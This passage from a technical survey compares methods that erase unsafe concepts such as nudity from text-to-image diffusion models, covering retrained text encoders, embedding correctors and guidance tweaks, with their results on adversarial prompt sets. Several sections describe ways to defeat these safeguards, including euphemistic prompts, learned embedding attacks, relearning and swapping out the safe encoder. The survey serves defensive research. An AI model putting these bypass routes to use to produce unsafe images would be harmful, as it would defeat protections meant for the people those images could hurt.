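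### Training the first block towards a target in the last

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) trains a much smaller part of the encoder. Earlier work had traced visual attributes to CLIP's first transformer block, where Diff-QuickFix edits one matrix. Diff-QuickFix did poorly on nudity, which 7.09% of the "sexual" I2P prompts still produced, and it lowered the CLIP score from 31.0 to 27.3. When Lee and colleagues pushed the first block's output towards random directions, only 0.75% of the prompts still produced nudity, but the CLIP score fell to 18.7.

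Their explanation is that the first block holds basic features that many concepts share, and the full meaning of a sentence forms only in the last blocks. Their method, HiRM, therefore trains the weights of the first block but measures the loss at the output of the last:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl\lVert h_t^{(L)} - c\,r_t\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

Here $h_t^{(L)}$ is the last block's vector at position $t$, $r_t$ is the target for that position, and $c$ sets the strength. The blocks in between stay frozen, so the first block has to change to bring their combined output to the target.

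One version uses random targets, while the other, HiRM-S, uses meaningful ones. For a painter's style, the target is the vector of a broader category such as "painting". Nudity has no obvious broader category, so Lee and colleagues subtract a direction for nudity from the unsafe prompt's own vectors. They find this direction by comparing prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" with "woman in the apartment". The subtraction should preserve the apartment, so HiRM-S resembles a good anchor more than DES does.

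HiRM-S lowered ASR from 17.80% to 0.66% on I2P and from 67.90% to 3.30% on MMA, while reducing the CLIP score by about one point. Training requires no harmless prompts and only 1.6 GB of memory, a tenth of what ESD uses. But the loss treats every position alike, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may suppress information unrelated to the concept.

These results seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that training only the first layers in AdvUnlearn was enough for objects and styles but not for nudity. HiRM-S trains only the first block, yet its failure rate on UnlearnDiffAtk was 19.01%, about a quarter of the unedited model's rate. The full AdvUnlearn left about a fifth. The methods use different losses and the papers have different baselines, so the findings can both be right. The comparison suggests that the training target matters at least as much as the choice of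 layers.

### TEA: defeating a discriminator

TEA again uses pairs of unsafe prompts and anchors. Farashah and colleagues adapt a technique from domain adaptation that trains a network to produce representations that do not reveal which of two sources an input came from. In TEA, the two sources are the unsafe prompts and the anchors.

A second, very small network, the discriminator $D$, receives the vector at one position of a prompt and outputs the probability that it came from a concept prompt. Write $h_t^c$ for a vector from a concept prompt and $h_t^a$ for one from an anchor. The discriminator trains to minimise

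$$L_D = -\operatorname*{mean}_t \log D(h_t^c) - \operatorname*{mean}_t \log\bigl(1-D(h_t^a)\bigr),$$

where the means run over every position except the padding. The encoder then trains to make the discriminator mistake concept prompts for anchors, while keeping the anchors close to their original vectors $h_t^{a,0}$:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\operatorname*{mean}_t \log\bigl(1-D(h_t^c)\bigr), \qquad L_{\text{pres}} = \operatorname*{mean}_t\bigl(1-\cos(h_t^a,h_t^{a,0})\bigr),$$

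$$L_{\text{enc}} = \lambda_{\text{adv}}L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{pres}}L_{\text{pres}} .$$

Suppose the discriminator gives the vector at "woman" in "topless woman in garden" a probability of 0.9. That position adds $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$ to $L_{\text{adv}}$. If the encoder changes the vector until the discriminator outputs 0.5, which is no better than chance, the contribution falls to about 0.7. Training alternates between the two networks, so the discriminator then learns to detect some other difference, and the encoder has to remove that too.

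The discriminator always receives anchor vectors from the current encoder. When Farashah and colleagues used the original encoder's vectors instead, the discriminator soon became so accurate that the encoder could learn nothing useful from it, probably because any trace of training was then enough to identify a concept prompt.

Training makes two passes over the 250 pairs in batches of 32, for about 16 updates. Aligning every position worked much better on MMA than aligning only hand-marked words.

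### The bound and its proof

Farashah and colleagues justify the method with an inequality. Let $D_c$ and $D_a$ be the distributions of embeddings that the retrained encoder produces from concept prompts and from safe prompts. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a set of classifiers $\eta$ that label an embedding 0 or 1. The divergence between the two distributions is

$$d_{\mathcal H}(D_a,D_c) = 2\sup_{\eta\in\mathcal H}\Bigl|\Pr_{z\sim D_a}[\eta(z)=1]-\Pr_{z\sim D_c}[\eta(z)=1]\Bigr| .$$

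It is 0 if no classifier in the set can tell the distributions apart, and 2 if one of them does so perfectly. If $R_c$ and $R_a$ are the probabilities that the model draws the concept for a concept prompt and for a safe prompt, then

$$R_c \le R_a + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H}(D_a,D_c) .$$

For the proof, let $h(z)$ be the probability that the frozen image network draws the concept when it receives the embedding $z$. Then $R_c$ is the mean of $h$ over $D_c$, and $R_a$ is its mean over $D_a$. Since $h$ lies between 0 and 1, its mean under any distribution equals $\int_0^1 \Pr[h(z)>t]\,dt$. Subtracting one mean from the other gives

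$$R_c - R_a = \int_0^1\Bigl(\Pr_{z\sim D_c}[h(z)>t]-\Pr_{z\sim D_a}[h(z)>t]\Bigr)dt .$$

For each $t$, the rule "answer 1 if $h(z)>t$" is a classifier. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains all these classifiers, the bracket is at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H}$ for every $t$, by the definition of the divergence. Its integral over $t$ from 0 to 1 is therefore also at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H}$, which proves the bound.

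For example, suppose that anchors produce nudity 1% of the time, and that the best classifier outputs 1 for 60% of concept embeddings and 40% of safe ones. The divergence is then 0.4, so concept prompts produce nudity at most 21% of the time.

The two terms correspond to the two parts of the encoder's loss. $L_{\text{pres}}$ preserves the anchors' behavior, so $R_a$ stays near zero, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is meant to shrink the divergence.

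### What the bound leaves open

The bound applies only to the distribution of prompts it is stated for. Making the embeddings of literal training prompts resemble those of the anchors guarantees nothing about a metaphor such as "a man in his birthday suit". The same inequality holds for a distribution of metaphors, but the training would not have reduced its divergence term.

The discriminator also doesn't match the theory. The set $\mathcal{H}$ has to contain rules based on $h$, which depends on the behaviour of the entire image network, but TEA's discriminator has only two layers and receives one vector at a time. It could fail to distinguish two sets of prompts whose vectors look the same at each position but combine differently, which is worrying when a meaning arises from the combination. Farashah and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game has an equilibrium where the two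 distributions are identical, but the proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and 16 updates are unlikely to reach that equilibrium.

Even identical distributions would not ensure a similar context. If "nude woman standing in lake" took on the embedding of a ballet anchor and a prompt for a nude ballet dancer took on the embedding of a lake anchor, the divergence would be zero and both users would get the wrong picture. TEA seems to keep the setting in Farashah and colleagues' examples. The bound does not require this, so it probably happens because training changes the encoder so little.

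### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Farashah and colleagues compared the encoder methods on three adversarial sets:

| Method | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Mean ASR | FID | CLIP score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93.20% | 98.13% | 86.40% | 92.58% | – | 31.45 | – |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.10% | 65.42% | 50.37% | 55.96% | 10.34 | 31.10 | not reported |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.10% | 0.93% | 1.10% | 1.38% | 14.37 | 29.17 | about 15 hours |
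| DES | 1.50% | 0.93% | 1.10% | 1.18% | 14.08 | 30.48 | about 90 seconds |
| TEA | 1.20% | 0.00% | 2.21% | 1.14% | 13.96 | 30.72 | about 5 seconds |

TEA has the lowest mean ASR, but its lead is too small to mean much. On the 1,000 prompts of MMA, TEA and DES differ by three images. TEA's main advantages are that it trains quickly, needs only 250 pairs, and has a CLIP score well above AdvUnlearn's. It also had the lowest ASR of the methods tested when attackers had full access to the edited model.

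The ablation of the loss weights gives another reason not to read much into small differences:

| $\lambda_{\text{pres}}$ | $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ | MMA | P4D | Mean ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.90% | 1.84% | 1.25% | 48.13 | 30.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50% | 0.74% | 0.41% | 52.65 | 30.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.20% | 2.21% | 1.14% | 46.50 | 30.65 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.90% | 1.47% | 1.12% | 46.41 | 30.54 |
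| 2.0 | 0.5 | 11.20% | 3.68% | 4.96% | 42.63 | 30.97 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.40% | 2.21% | 1.87% | 45.24 | 30.70 |

FID is much higher here than in the previous table because it comes from 1,000 images instead of 5,000, and small samples inflate it. Ring-A-Bell stayed at 0.00% throughout.

As expected, stronger preservation improved ordinary images at both values of $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$. A higher weight on erasure did not always improve erasure, since doubling it at $\lambda_{\text{pres}}=1.0$ raised ASR on MMA from 1.20% to 1.90%. That increase is probably noise, and it is larger than the gap between TEA and DES. Only the setting with the most preservation and the least erasure did clearly worse, so developers can choose from a fairly wide range of weights.

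TEA can also erase several concepts at once, with a separate discriminator for each. After it erased one celebrity, a face recogniser still identified 89.7% of the images of 100 other celebrities, almost the same as for the unedited model. After it erased ten, the figure fell to 82.6%. In both cases, the recogniser identified the erased celebrities in less than 1% of their images. This drop for the other celebrities is moderate over-erasure, and would presumably get worse with longer lists.

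### How separable the prompts remain

To check whether TEA reduces the divergence, Farashah and colleagues measured it at each layer. They averaged each prompt's vectors, trained a linear classifier on half of the data to separate concept prompts from anchors, and recorded its error $\varepsilon$ on the other half. They estimated the divergence as $2(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 when it is perfect.

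The original encoder kept the two groups separable at every layer. TEA lowered their estimated separability at every transformer layer, most of all in the last ones, which are closest to what the image network receives. A control test compared concept prompts with unrelated COCO captions. The estimate stayed near 2, so the retrained encoder had not simply made all prompts alike.

The control also shows that the bound is weak in practice. If COCO captions stand in for the safe prompts, half the divergence is about 1, so the bound only limits the risk to about 100%. DES reduced separability less than TEA did but had nearly the same ASR, so making embeddings similar is one way to make concept prompts safe, but not the only one. DES gives unsafe prompts embeddings that a classifier can easily recognise, but the image network still generates harmless images from them.

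### Models with several encoders

Stable Diffusion 3.5 has three text encoders, two versions of CLIP and one T5. FLUX.1-dev has one CLIP encoder, which supplies a single summary vector, and one T5 encoder, which supplies a vector for each token position. A concept can reach the image through any encoder that a developer does not retrain.

When Lee and colleagues moved HiRM's retrained CLIP encoder into FLUX and kept the original T5, ASR fell from about 88% to about 40% on Ring-A-Bell, but only from 4.49% to 3.23% on I2P. The Ring-A-Bell result is surprisingly good for a method that changes one summary vector, but T5 evidently still carries a great deal of the malicious meaning. HiRM worked better when combined with ESD, which edits the image network. On one version of Ring-A-Bell, ASR was 41.05% with ESD alone and 12.63% with both.

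For Stable Diffusion 3.5, Farashah and colleagues retrained all three encoders, each with its own discriminator. T5 needed a higher learning rate and smaller batches. They then copied the retrained CLIP and T5 encoders into FLUX without further training, since both models use those architectures. The table shows the mean ASR on the same three sets.

| Model | Unedited | DES | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|
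| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 92.58% | 1.18% | 1.14% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5-large | 42.79% | 24.86% | 7.49% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 66.24% | 31.78% | 24.51% |

TEA left about 1% of the original failures on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 18% on version 3.5 and 37% on FLUX. According to a second judge, some of the FLUX failures were false alarms on clothed people, but the trend still suggests that results on the oldest model may not carry over to newer ones. TEA also lost more image quality than DES on version 3.5, with a CLIP score of 31.13 against 32.12.

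Ahn and Jung report much better results for DES on FLUX. They trained FLUX's encoders directly and measured a mean ASR of 8.86%, though their abstract says 9.47%. On Ring-A-Bell they measured 11.21%, while Farashah and colleagues measured 65.82%. If Farashah and colleagues used DES encoders copied from Stable Diffusion 3.5, as they did for TEA, the gap may be due to copied encoders being less effective than ones trained for the model. TEA might then also do better on FLUX if trained directly on it, which would take only a few seconds or minutes.

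### Putting the concept back

These methods only stop the encoder from producing output that leads the image network to draw nudity. The network itself can still draw it, as Zhang and colleagues' tests of AdvUnlearn suggest. An attack that used a specially trained vector in place of a word brought nudity back in 39.44% of cases, compared with 21.13% for the strongest attack that used text.

DES can still be effective when the model starts from a nude picture. Ahn and Jung tested it on inpainting, in which the model redraws part of a given picture. DES reduced the mean ASR from 58.20% to 20.08%, not far above the 15.57% of input pictures that the detector had flagged before inpainting.

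Someone who can change the weights is a more serious threat. They could try relearning, which means fine-tuning an edited model on a small amount of data until the erased concept returns. Farashah and colleagues did not test relearning, which they consider outside the scope of their work. The edit would probably not withstand it, since 16 updates were enough to suppress the concept in the encoder and the image network never lost it.

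An attacker with a downloaded copy of the model may not need to fine-tune it. Because the text encoder can be swapped in an existing model, a user can replace the safe encoder with CLIP's original, which is public. Retraining the encoder therefore makes most sense for a company that runs the model on its own servers. Lee and colleagues likewise intend HiRM for deployments that a provider or platform controls.

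## Correcting the prompt embedding at generation time

A company that runs an image model on its own servers can correct unsafe prompt embeddings as requests arrive, without editing the model. It can do this with a small module between the text encoder and the image network. Because the original weights stay the same, any prompt whose embedding the module doesn't change produces exactly the same image as before. A permanent edit to the model can also change the images for safe prompts, because the new weights process every prompt.

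The developer then has to decide which prompts the module should correct. If the module reacts only to suspicious words, it will miss prompts whose malicious meaning is implied, for the same reason that keyword erasure does.

### SAFREE: projecting tokens away from listed terms

SAFREE, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, needs no training. The developer lists unsafe terms, such as "nudity" and "pornography", and the text encoder turns each into a vector. These vectors are the columns of a matrix $C$, and their combinations make up the "toxic subspace". SAFREE removes the part of a token's vector $v$ that lies in this subspace by an orthogonal projection, which in its basic form is

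$$v' = v - C\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}v .$$

Tu and colleagues' method removes unsafe directions from every prompt vector, while SAFREE projects them out only for the tokens it flags. SAFREE masks each token in turn and measures how far the rest of the prompt lies from the unsafe subspace. It flags a token if masking it moves the prompt noticeably further away. Tan, Wang and Wang (2026) note in *DTVI* that SAFREE also weakens some features of the latent during generation.

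A single token that stands out therefore triggers SAFREE. This can happen even in a prompt with no suspicious words if the encoder gives an innocent word an unsafe vector, as it might for "suit" in "a man in his birthday suit". But if a long description spreads the unsafe meaning over many words, removing any one of them changes little, and SAFREE may flag nothing.

### Embedding Sanitizer: a score for every token

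Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, train a module to do the scoring. Their Embedding Sanitizer has two parts. A six-layer transformer reads the prompt embedding and outputs, for each position $i$, a vector $t_i$ that represents the unsafe content there. A smaller network turns $t_i$ into a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The corrected vector is

$$e_i' = e_i - \alpha\, s_i\, t_i ,$$

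where $\alpha$ sets the strength. There is no on/off trigger. Every prompt passes through the module, and low scores are supposed to keep the harmless parts intact.

The training prompts are strings of random tokens, whereas other methods use carefully matched scenes. Qiu and colleagues insert "nude" at a random place in one copy of a string and "dressed" in the other, then train the module to make the two embeddings match. They do the same for six other pairs, such as "violent" and "peaceful". Replacing the random strings with 50,000 coherent sentences from a language model reduced the erasure rate on MMA, which is the share of the original model's unsafe detections that disappear, from 85.15% to 48.36%. Qiu and colleagues conclude that coherent sentences are unnecessary. However, there were about 320,000 random strings, so the difference may come from their variety.

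Random strings sometimes contain a synonym such as "topless", which would appear in the safe copy too. Training towards that copy would teach the module to leave "topless" unchanged. Qiu and colleagues therefore pass both copies through the module and compare the outputs. This raised the score for "topless" from 0.031 to 0.44, and the erasure rate on MMA from 57.30% to 85.15%. The module could make any two outputs match by mapping every prompt to the same vector, so a second loss keeps the embeddings of ordinary captions close to the originals. Without that loss, the CLIP score fell from 31.00 to 27.07.

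Qiu and colleagues print the scores for a few phrases:

| Token | Context | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "nude" | nude person | 0.99 |
| "person" | nude person | 0.62 |
| "naked" | synonym, not in the training pairs | 0.90 |
| "topless" | synonym, not in the training pairs | 0.44 |
| "suit" | birthday suit | 0.64 |
| "suit" | formal suit | 0.05 |
| "porn star" | implied content | 0.30 |

So a prompt with no suspicious word can get a strong correction. The closed-form edits and the retrained encoders left open whether CLIP places a euphemism near the literal words. It does for "birthday suit", whose cosine similarity with "nude" is 0.61, compared with 0.13 for "formal suit". This is only one idiom, and a common one, so the same may not hold for a newly invented metaphor. But it is more direct evidence than any of the attack success rates (ASRs).

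The module uses $\alpha=1$ in training and $\alpha=3$ by default at generation time. If training has worked, $s_i t_i$ is roughly the difference between the unsafe vector and its anchor, so tripling it moves the vector well past the anchor. This presumably improves protection but leaves an embedding that no longer matches any particular safe prompt. Qiu and colleagues suggest raising $\alpha$ for users with repeated violations, which would be hard to do with edited weights.

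The erasure rate was 90.21% on the "sexual" prompts of I2P and averaged 91.73% on three adversarial sets. It was only 68.13% for hate and 66.54% for illegal activity, perhaps because training the module to move "hateful" towards "loving" and "illegal" towards "legal" gives it little information about what such pictures contain. The CLIP score on ordinary captions was 31.00, compared with 31.31 for the original model.

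### MapRoute: learning to leave other prompts alone

In *MapRoute* (CVPR 2026), Li, Liang and colleagues focus on protecting unrelated prompts. They train a separate small network, called a mapper, for each concept and place it after the text encoder.

Training begins by teaching the mapper to do nothing. It receives 15,000 common words and two-word phrases from image captions, and learns to return each embedding unchanged. In the next stage, it learns to send the target concept to a replacement. If $E$ is the encoder, $M$ the mapper, $c$ the target and $r$ its replacement, the loss is

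$$\lVert M(E(c))-E(r)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{w}\lVert M(E(w))-E(w)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{n}\lVert M(E(n))-E(n)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $w$ is an entry in the dictionary and $n$ is one of 8,578 people's names. The second term is essential. Without it, a classifier recognised the objects that should have survived in only 19.49% of images, compared with 99.53% for the full method.

When many mappers are available, a routing step ranks the target concepts by their cosine similarity to the whole prompt and applies the top $k$ mappers one after another. The rule has no minimum similarity, so it selects $k$ mappers even for a harmless prompt, such as one about a teapot. The method relies on the mappers having been trained to leave such prompts unchanged.

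An implied prompt can therefore activate the right mapper, but the mapper may then leave the prompt unchanged. Li and colleagues train each mapper on the target's name and a set of related terms, and "birthday" and "suit" are presumably both common enough to be in the dictionary of things to preserve. A mapper for nudity might treat "birthday suit" as the target or as something to preserve. Li and colleagues did not test nudity, adversarial prompts or implied prompts, so we can't tell which.

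The method erased objects much more reliably than MACE in the reported tests. When each of ten kinds of object was erased in turn, the classifier still recognised the target in 0.50% of images on average, against 8.49% for MACE. For synonyms, the figures were 0.92% and 10.53%. The synonym test may be easier than it looks, because the training targets already included related terms such as "kitten" for "cat".

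Li and colleagues also report that the choice of replacement, such as a truck for an actress, hardly affects how well MapRoute removes the target. This makes the method convenient for copyright, where no particular replacement is needed, but safety work still needs a replacement with a similar context.

### CGCE: a classifier for the whole prompt

*CGCE* (Nguyen and Patel, 2025) separates detection from correction. A small classifier estimates from the embedding the probability that the prompt contains the concept. If the probability is 0.5 or less, the embedding goes to the image network unchanged. If it is higher, the module corrects the embedding.

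The classifier is trained on 1,000 pairs of prompts generated by language models, such as "A woman cooking in the kitchen" and the same sentence with "nude". It compares the prompt with a short list of concept words through a cross-attention layer, where queries come from the prompt tokens and keys and values come from the concept tokens. The importance $s_i$ of a prompt token is its largest attention weight on any concept token. The classifier combines the prompt tokens into one vector according to their importance and computes the probability $f(e)$ from it.

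The correction uses the classifier's gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the embedding would raise the probability fastest. The module moves the opposite way:

$$g = s\odot\nabla_e f(e), \qquad e' = e - \eta\,\frac{\lVert e\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\,g .$$

Multiplying by $s$ concentrates the change on the tokens most related to the concept. The module repeats the step until the probability falls below the threshold, usually after one or two steps. This resembles TEA, which retrains the encoder to fool a discriminator, except that CGCE changes only the current prompt's embedding and leaves the classifier fixed. Moving an input along a classifier's gradient is also a well-known way to fool the classifier without changing what the input means. The images suggest that this usually does not happen here, but a low probability after correction does not prove that the prompt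 has become safe.

A prompt with no suspicious words can trigger the correction if its overall embedding resembles those of the unsafe training prompts. Because the training pairs name the concept explicitly, catching such prompts again depends on the encoder. However, CGCE did well on a small set of story-like prompts that avoid explicit words.

The classifier detected more than 99% of about 3,000 nudity prompts, but it also flagged 7.18% of harmless COCO captions with CLIP and 11.32% with T5. On the 2,154 captions it wrongly flagged, the CLIP score fell from 31.81 to 30.68, which is a tolerable loss. Nguyen and Patel argue that such mistakes do little harm because the gradients for harmless tokens are tiny, but the formula divides by $\lVert g\rVert$, which cancels the size of the gradient. With $\eta=1$, their setting for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, every step therefore moves the embedding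 by a distance equal to its own length.

This loss is also too small to explain the drop across all of COCO. If 7.18% of captions lose 1.13 points and the rest lose nothing, the average should fall by about 0.08, but it reportedly fell by 0.28, from 31.31 to 31.03. The two sets of scores may come from different runs, but the damage is slight either way.

### Tokens or the whole prompt

Nguyen and Patel's main argument against SAFREE is that it can miss unsafe meaning that T5 spreads to other tokens. In their test prompt, "A woman naked posing for a photo shoot", T5's vector for "woman" can also encode the nudity, but CLIP's cannot. SAFREE flagged and corrected "naked" but didn't change "woman", and the image still showed nudity.

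They then forced SAFREE to project every token, and the image showed only partial clothing, so choosing the wrong tokens can't be the whole problem. They attribute the rest to T5's vectors lying in a narrow cone, where a linear projection can't separate one meaning from another. This is plausible, but they infer it from one prompt and some earlier work on language models.

The table shows their ASRs for nudity. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX both use T5 alongside CLIP.

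| Model | Method | I2P | MMA | P4D | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 36.41% | 63.60% | 75.74% | 97.19% |
| | SAFREE | 12.35% | 44.70% | 48.90% | 74.74% |
| | CGCE | 4.62% | 1.90% | 4.41% | 3.87% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | None | 31.90% | 25.20% | 69.85% | 83.86% |
| | SAFREE, no negative prompt | 29.97% | 21.60% | 60.29% | 76.79% |
| | SAFREE | 16.40% | 5.90% | 41.18% | 58.10% |
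| | CGCE | 9.98% | 0.40% | 7.72% | 2.81% |
| FLUX | None | 38.56% | 55.20% | 77.94% | 97.19% |
| | SAFREE | 37.81% | 53.90% | 74.63% | 87.89% |
| | CGCE | 8.06% | 1.50% | 3.31% | 0.70% |

On Stable Diffusion 3, most of SAFREE's effect came from a negative prompt, which steers generation away from a listed term. SAFREE did almost nothing on FLUX, which has no negative prompts. CGCE was far better throughout, but in its worst result, which is not in the table, it left 27.46% on UnlearnDiffAtk with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

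These figures come from researchers with a competing method, and other competitors have reported better results for SAFREE. On UnlearnDiffAtk, Nguyen and Patel measured 80.99% for SAFREE with Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured 28.2%. The baselines also differ (97.18% and 63.8%), but not by enough to explain the gap.

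The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of scoring tokens rather than whole prompts, because CGCE has a trained classifier and SAFREE has only a list of terms. The Embedding Sanitizer scores tokens one by one and still distinguishes "birthday suit" from "formal suit", because each vector it receives already reflects the preceding words and its own transformer layers add context from the rest of the prompt. The important factor seems to be whether a token's score can reflect the sentence around it. If it can, scoring tokens has the advantage of showing the developer which word caused the correction.

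Whole-prompt detection should be better for harm that comes only from a combination, such as drink-driving, where neither the wine nor the car should get a high score by itself. Nguyen and Patel say that their classifier can learn such combinations. It might, but their training pairs mostly differ by one explicit word, so they do little to teach it this.

Tan and colleagues' method, DTVI, has no trigger and corrects every token instead of choosing between them. For each category of harm, it finds an unsafe direction $w_c$ and subtracts the part of each token's vector that lies along it. It then moves the whole embedding away from the average difference between unsafe and safe prompts, and caps the total change at 10% of the embedding's length. This change is small compared with CGCE's step, which makes sense because DTVI also corrects harmless prompts.

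Strangely, Tan and colleagues find DTVI's $w_c$ by training a linear classifier to separate the harmful categories from one another, so the direction for nudity distinguishes nudity from violence or hate, not from safe content. DTVI uses safe prompts only in its second step.

DTVI adds a correction inside the image network, because some unsafe meaning may remain in the text. Tan and colleagues give the example "a woman, renaissance style, art", which can imply a nude. At each step, DTVI weakens cross-attention features that point in an unsafe direction. According to the abstract, DTVI prevented 94.43% of the original model's unsafe images on sexual content and 88.56% across seven categories. Tan and colleagues did not compare DTVI with SAFREE, although SAFREE is one of the methods they criticise for correcting single tokens.

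### When an erased model ignores the name

Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that combining a permanent edit with a correction at generation time often works less well than a developer might reasonably expect.

One of the methods they tested is Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), from 2023, which adds a negative term to classifier-free guidance. For a prompt $y$ and an unsafe term $n$, it changes the usual guided prediction $\tilde\epsilon(z_t,y)$ to

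$$\tilde\epsilon(z_t,y)-\mu\bigl(\epsilon(z_t,n)-\epsilon(z_t,\emptyset)\bigr),$$

where $\mu$ depends on how the prompt relates to the unsafe term. The bracket is the direction that the model associates with $n$. If an earlier edit has taught the model to treat "nudity" like an empty prompt, the bracket is close to zero and the guidance has nothing to push against.

The correction could even have the opposite effect on a model edited with ESD. After the edit, the bracketed term for "nudity" points away from nudity, so subtracting it steers the image back toward nudity. Shin and colleagues did not test ESD, but the formulas suggest that a developer should be careful about combining the two.

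They used DUO, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of unsafe and safe images, to prepare four versions with different amounts of erasure. To replace the names, they used a set of harmful images to recover a vector that the erased model still links to those images. This technique began as a way to expose incomplete erasure, and here it supplies the unsafe term for SLD or SAFREE. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that produced a safe image.

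| Concept | Erasure | DUO alone | SLD, named | SLD, learned | SAFREE, named | SAFREE, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Heaviest | 89.7% | 94.7% | 100% | 93.7% | 98.9% |
| | Heavy | 92.6% | 93.7% | 97.9% | 84.2% | 96.8% |
| | Light | 71.6% | 71.6% | 98.9% | 68.4% | 95.8% |
| | Lightest | 44.2% | 48.4% | 93.7% | 56.8% | 94.7% |
| Violence | Heaviest | 60.7% | 56.0% | 62.0% | 54.0% | 74.0% |
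| | Heavy | 75.3% | 77.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% | 93.3% |
| | Light | 61.3% | 76.0% | 88.0% | 79.3% | 94.7% |
| | Lightest | 18.7% | 58.0% | 76.0% | 57.3% | 83.3% |

The paper's title slightly overstates the problem. On the most lightly erased version, named guidance raised the success rate for violence from 18.7% to 58.0%, which fits the explanation because a lightly erased model should still respond to the name. But for nudity, named guidance rarely helped much and sometimes hurt, while the learned vector helped in every row.

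The learned vector also made the images less like those of the original model. For nudity with light erasure, similarity fell from 0.77 with DUO alone to 0.63 with SLD and 0.59 with SAFREE. Some of this drop is unavoidable because a safe image has to differ from an unsafe one. It is fairer to compare settings with similar scores. The lightest version with SLD and the learned vector reached 93.7% at a similarity of 0.71, while the heavy version of DUO alone reached 92.6% at 0.70. The combination was slightly better on both measures, but the nudity test had only 95 prompts.

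Finding the vector takes about 15 minutes and requires a collection of harmful images. A vector found on one version of the model worked nearly as well on the other three, so a developer may not need to repeat the process after each edit. Shin and colleagues tested this only on versions of one model, all produced with the same erasure method.

### Concepts with many forms

Violence can mean blood, a gunfight or a riot, which look very different from one another. Cai and colleagues argue that most erasure methods represent such a concept with a single signal, so they catch only its most obvious form.

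Their method represents each broad concept with 16 prototype vectors. For each concept, they write 400 pairs of prompts, each with an unsafe prompt that includes the concept and a safe one that is otherwise the same. They generate four images from each prompt, encode the images with CLIP, and subtract the encodings of the safe images from those of the unsafe ones. A clustering algorithm sorts the differences into 16 groups, and the centre of each group becomes a prototype. Since the image network accepts only text vectors, they then train a short sequence of these vectors for each prototype until CLIP's end-of-text output for the sequence points in the same direction as the prototype.

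The method compares the prompt's embedding with every prototype and uses the closest one as the unsafe term in negative guidance. If none is similar enough, the method does nothing. The comparison covers the whole prompt, so a description of a crowd with burning cars could trigger the correction even if it contains no word for violence.

Cai and colleagues claim that SAFREE and TRCE remove only part of the range. Their evidence is a figure with three prompts, in which both methods suppress bloodshed but not a gunfight or a riot. The claim is believable because TRCE's seven-category edit relied on 40 synonyms in total, and the violence terms Shin and colleagues used with SAFREE were "bleeding", "suffering", "with a gun" and "horror", none of which is close to a riot.

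The larger test gives less support to the claim that TRCE misses whole kinds of violence. On all seven categories of I2P, the Q16 classifier flagged 5.2% of images with prototypes, 5.7% with TRCE and 8.8% with SAFREE. For violence alone, the figures were 5.8%, 6.2% and 9.6%. If the claim were true, the gap between prototypes and TRCE on violence would probably be larger, unless I2P contains few riots or Q16 overlooks them. TRCE did better than prototypes on "shocking" content (8.2% against 10.1%) and illegal activity (3.4% against 5.5%). Chen and colleagues measured 2.0% overall for TRCE, well below what Cai and colleagues obtained.

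Varying the number of prototypes gives better evidence for the underlying idea. Detections of both sexual and shocking content fell as the number rose from one to 16, while a painter's style needed only one prototype and a cartoon character two. Broad concepts therefore seem to benefit from several directions, though the advantage over TRCE is small.

### Running cost and switching it off

Corrections at generation time add computation for each image. Nguyen and Patel timed SAFREE at 4.02 seconds per image and four models with edited weights at 2.72 to 2.78 seconds. Edited weights add no computation, so SAFREE takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary generation. CGCE took 2.76 seconds, and Qiu and colleagues found that the Embedding Sanitizer caused almost no slowdown.

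Cai and colleagues' timings disagree, at 1.0 second for SAFREE and 1.1 to 1.4 seconds for models with edited weights. The edited models should all run at about the same speed, so the spread suggests that these timings are too noisy to settle the matter. The 1.0 second they report for their own method is also surprisingly low, because negative guidance needs three predictions from the image network at each step, while ordinary guidance needs two.

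A more serious limit of all these modules is that someone who has downloaded the model can remove them without needing an attack. Each is either separate code between the encoder and the image network or an extra term in the guidance, so they can delete it and use the original embedding. Qiu and colleagues accept this limit and design their method for closed commercial services, where users can send prompts but can't change the code.

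They also trained the text encoder to imitate the sanitizer's output, to make the protection harder to remove. The average erasure rate on adversarial prompts fell from 91.73% to 81.21%, which is still respectable. But users can replace this encoder, as they can any retrained encoder, so the protection is only slightly harder to remove.

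## Testing with prompts that only imply the concept

Most attack success rates (ASRs) in erasure research come from I2P or one of the four adversarial sets. These rates measure fairly well whether a method resists those particular prompts, but they are weak evidence of whether it resists metaphor and euphemism, because the adversarial sets contain little of either and nobody reports how much I2P contains.

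### What the usual sets contain

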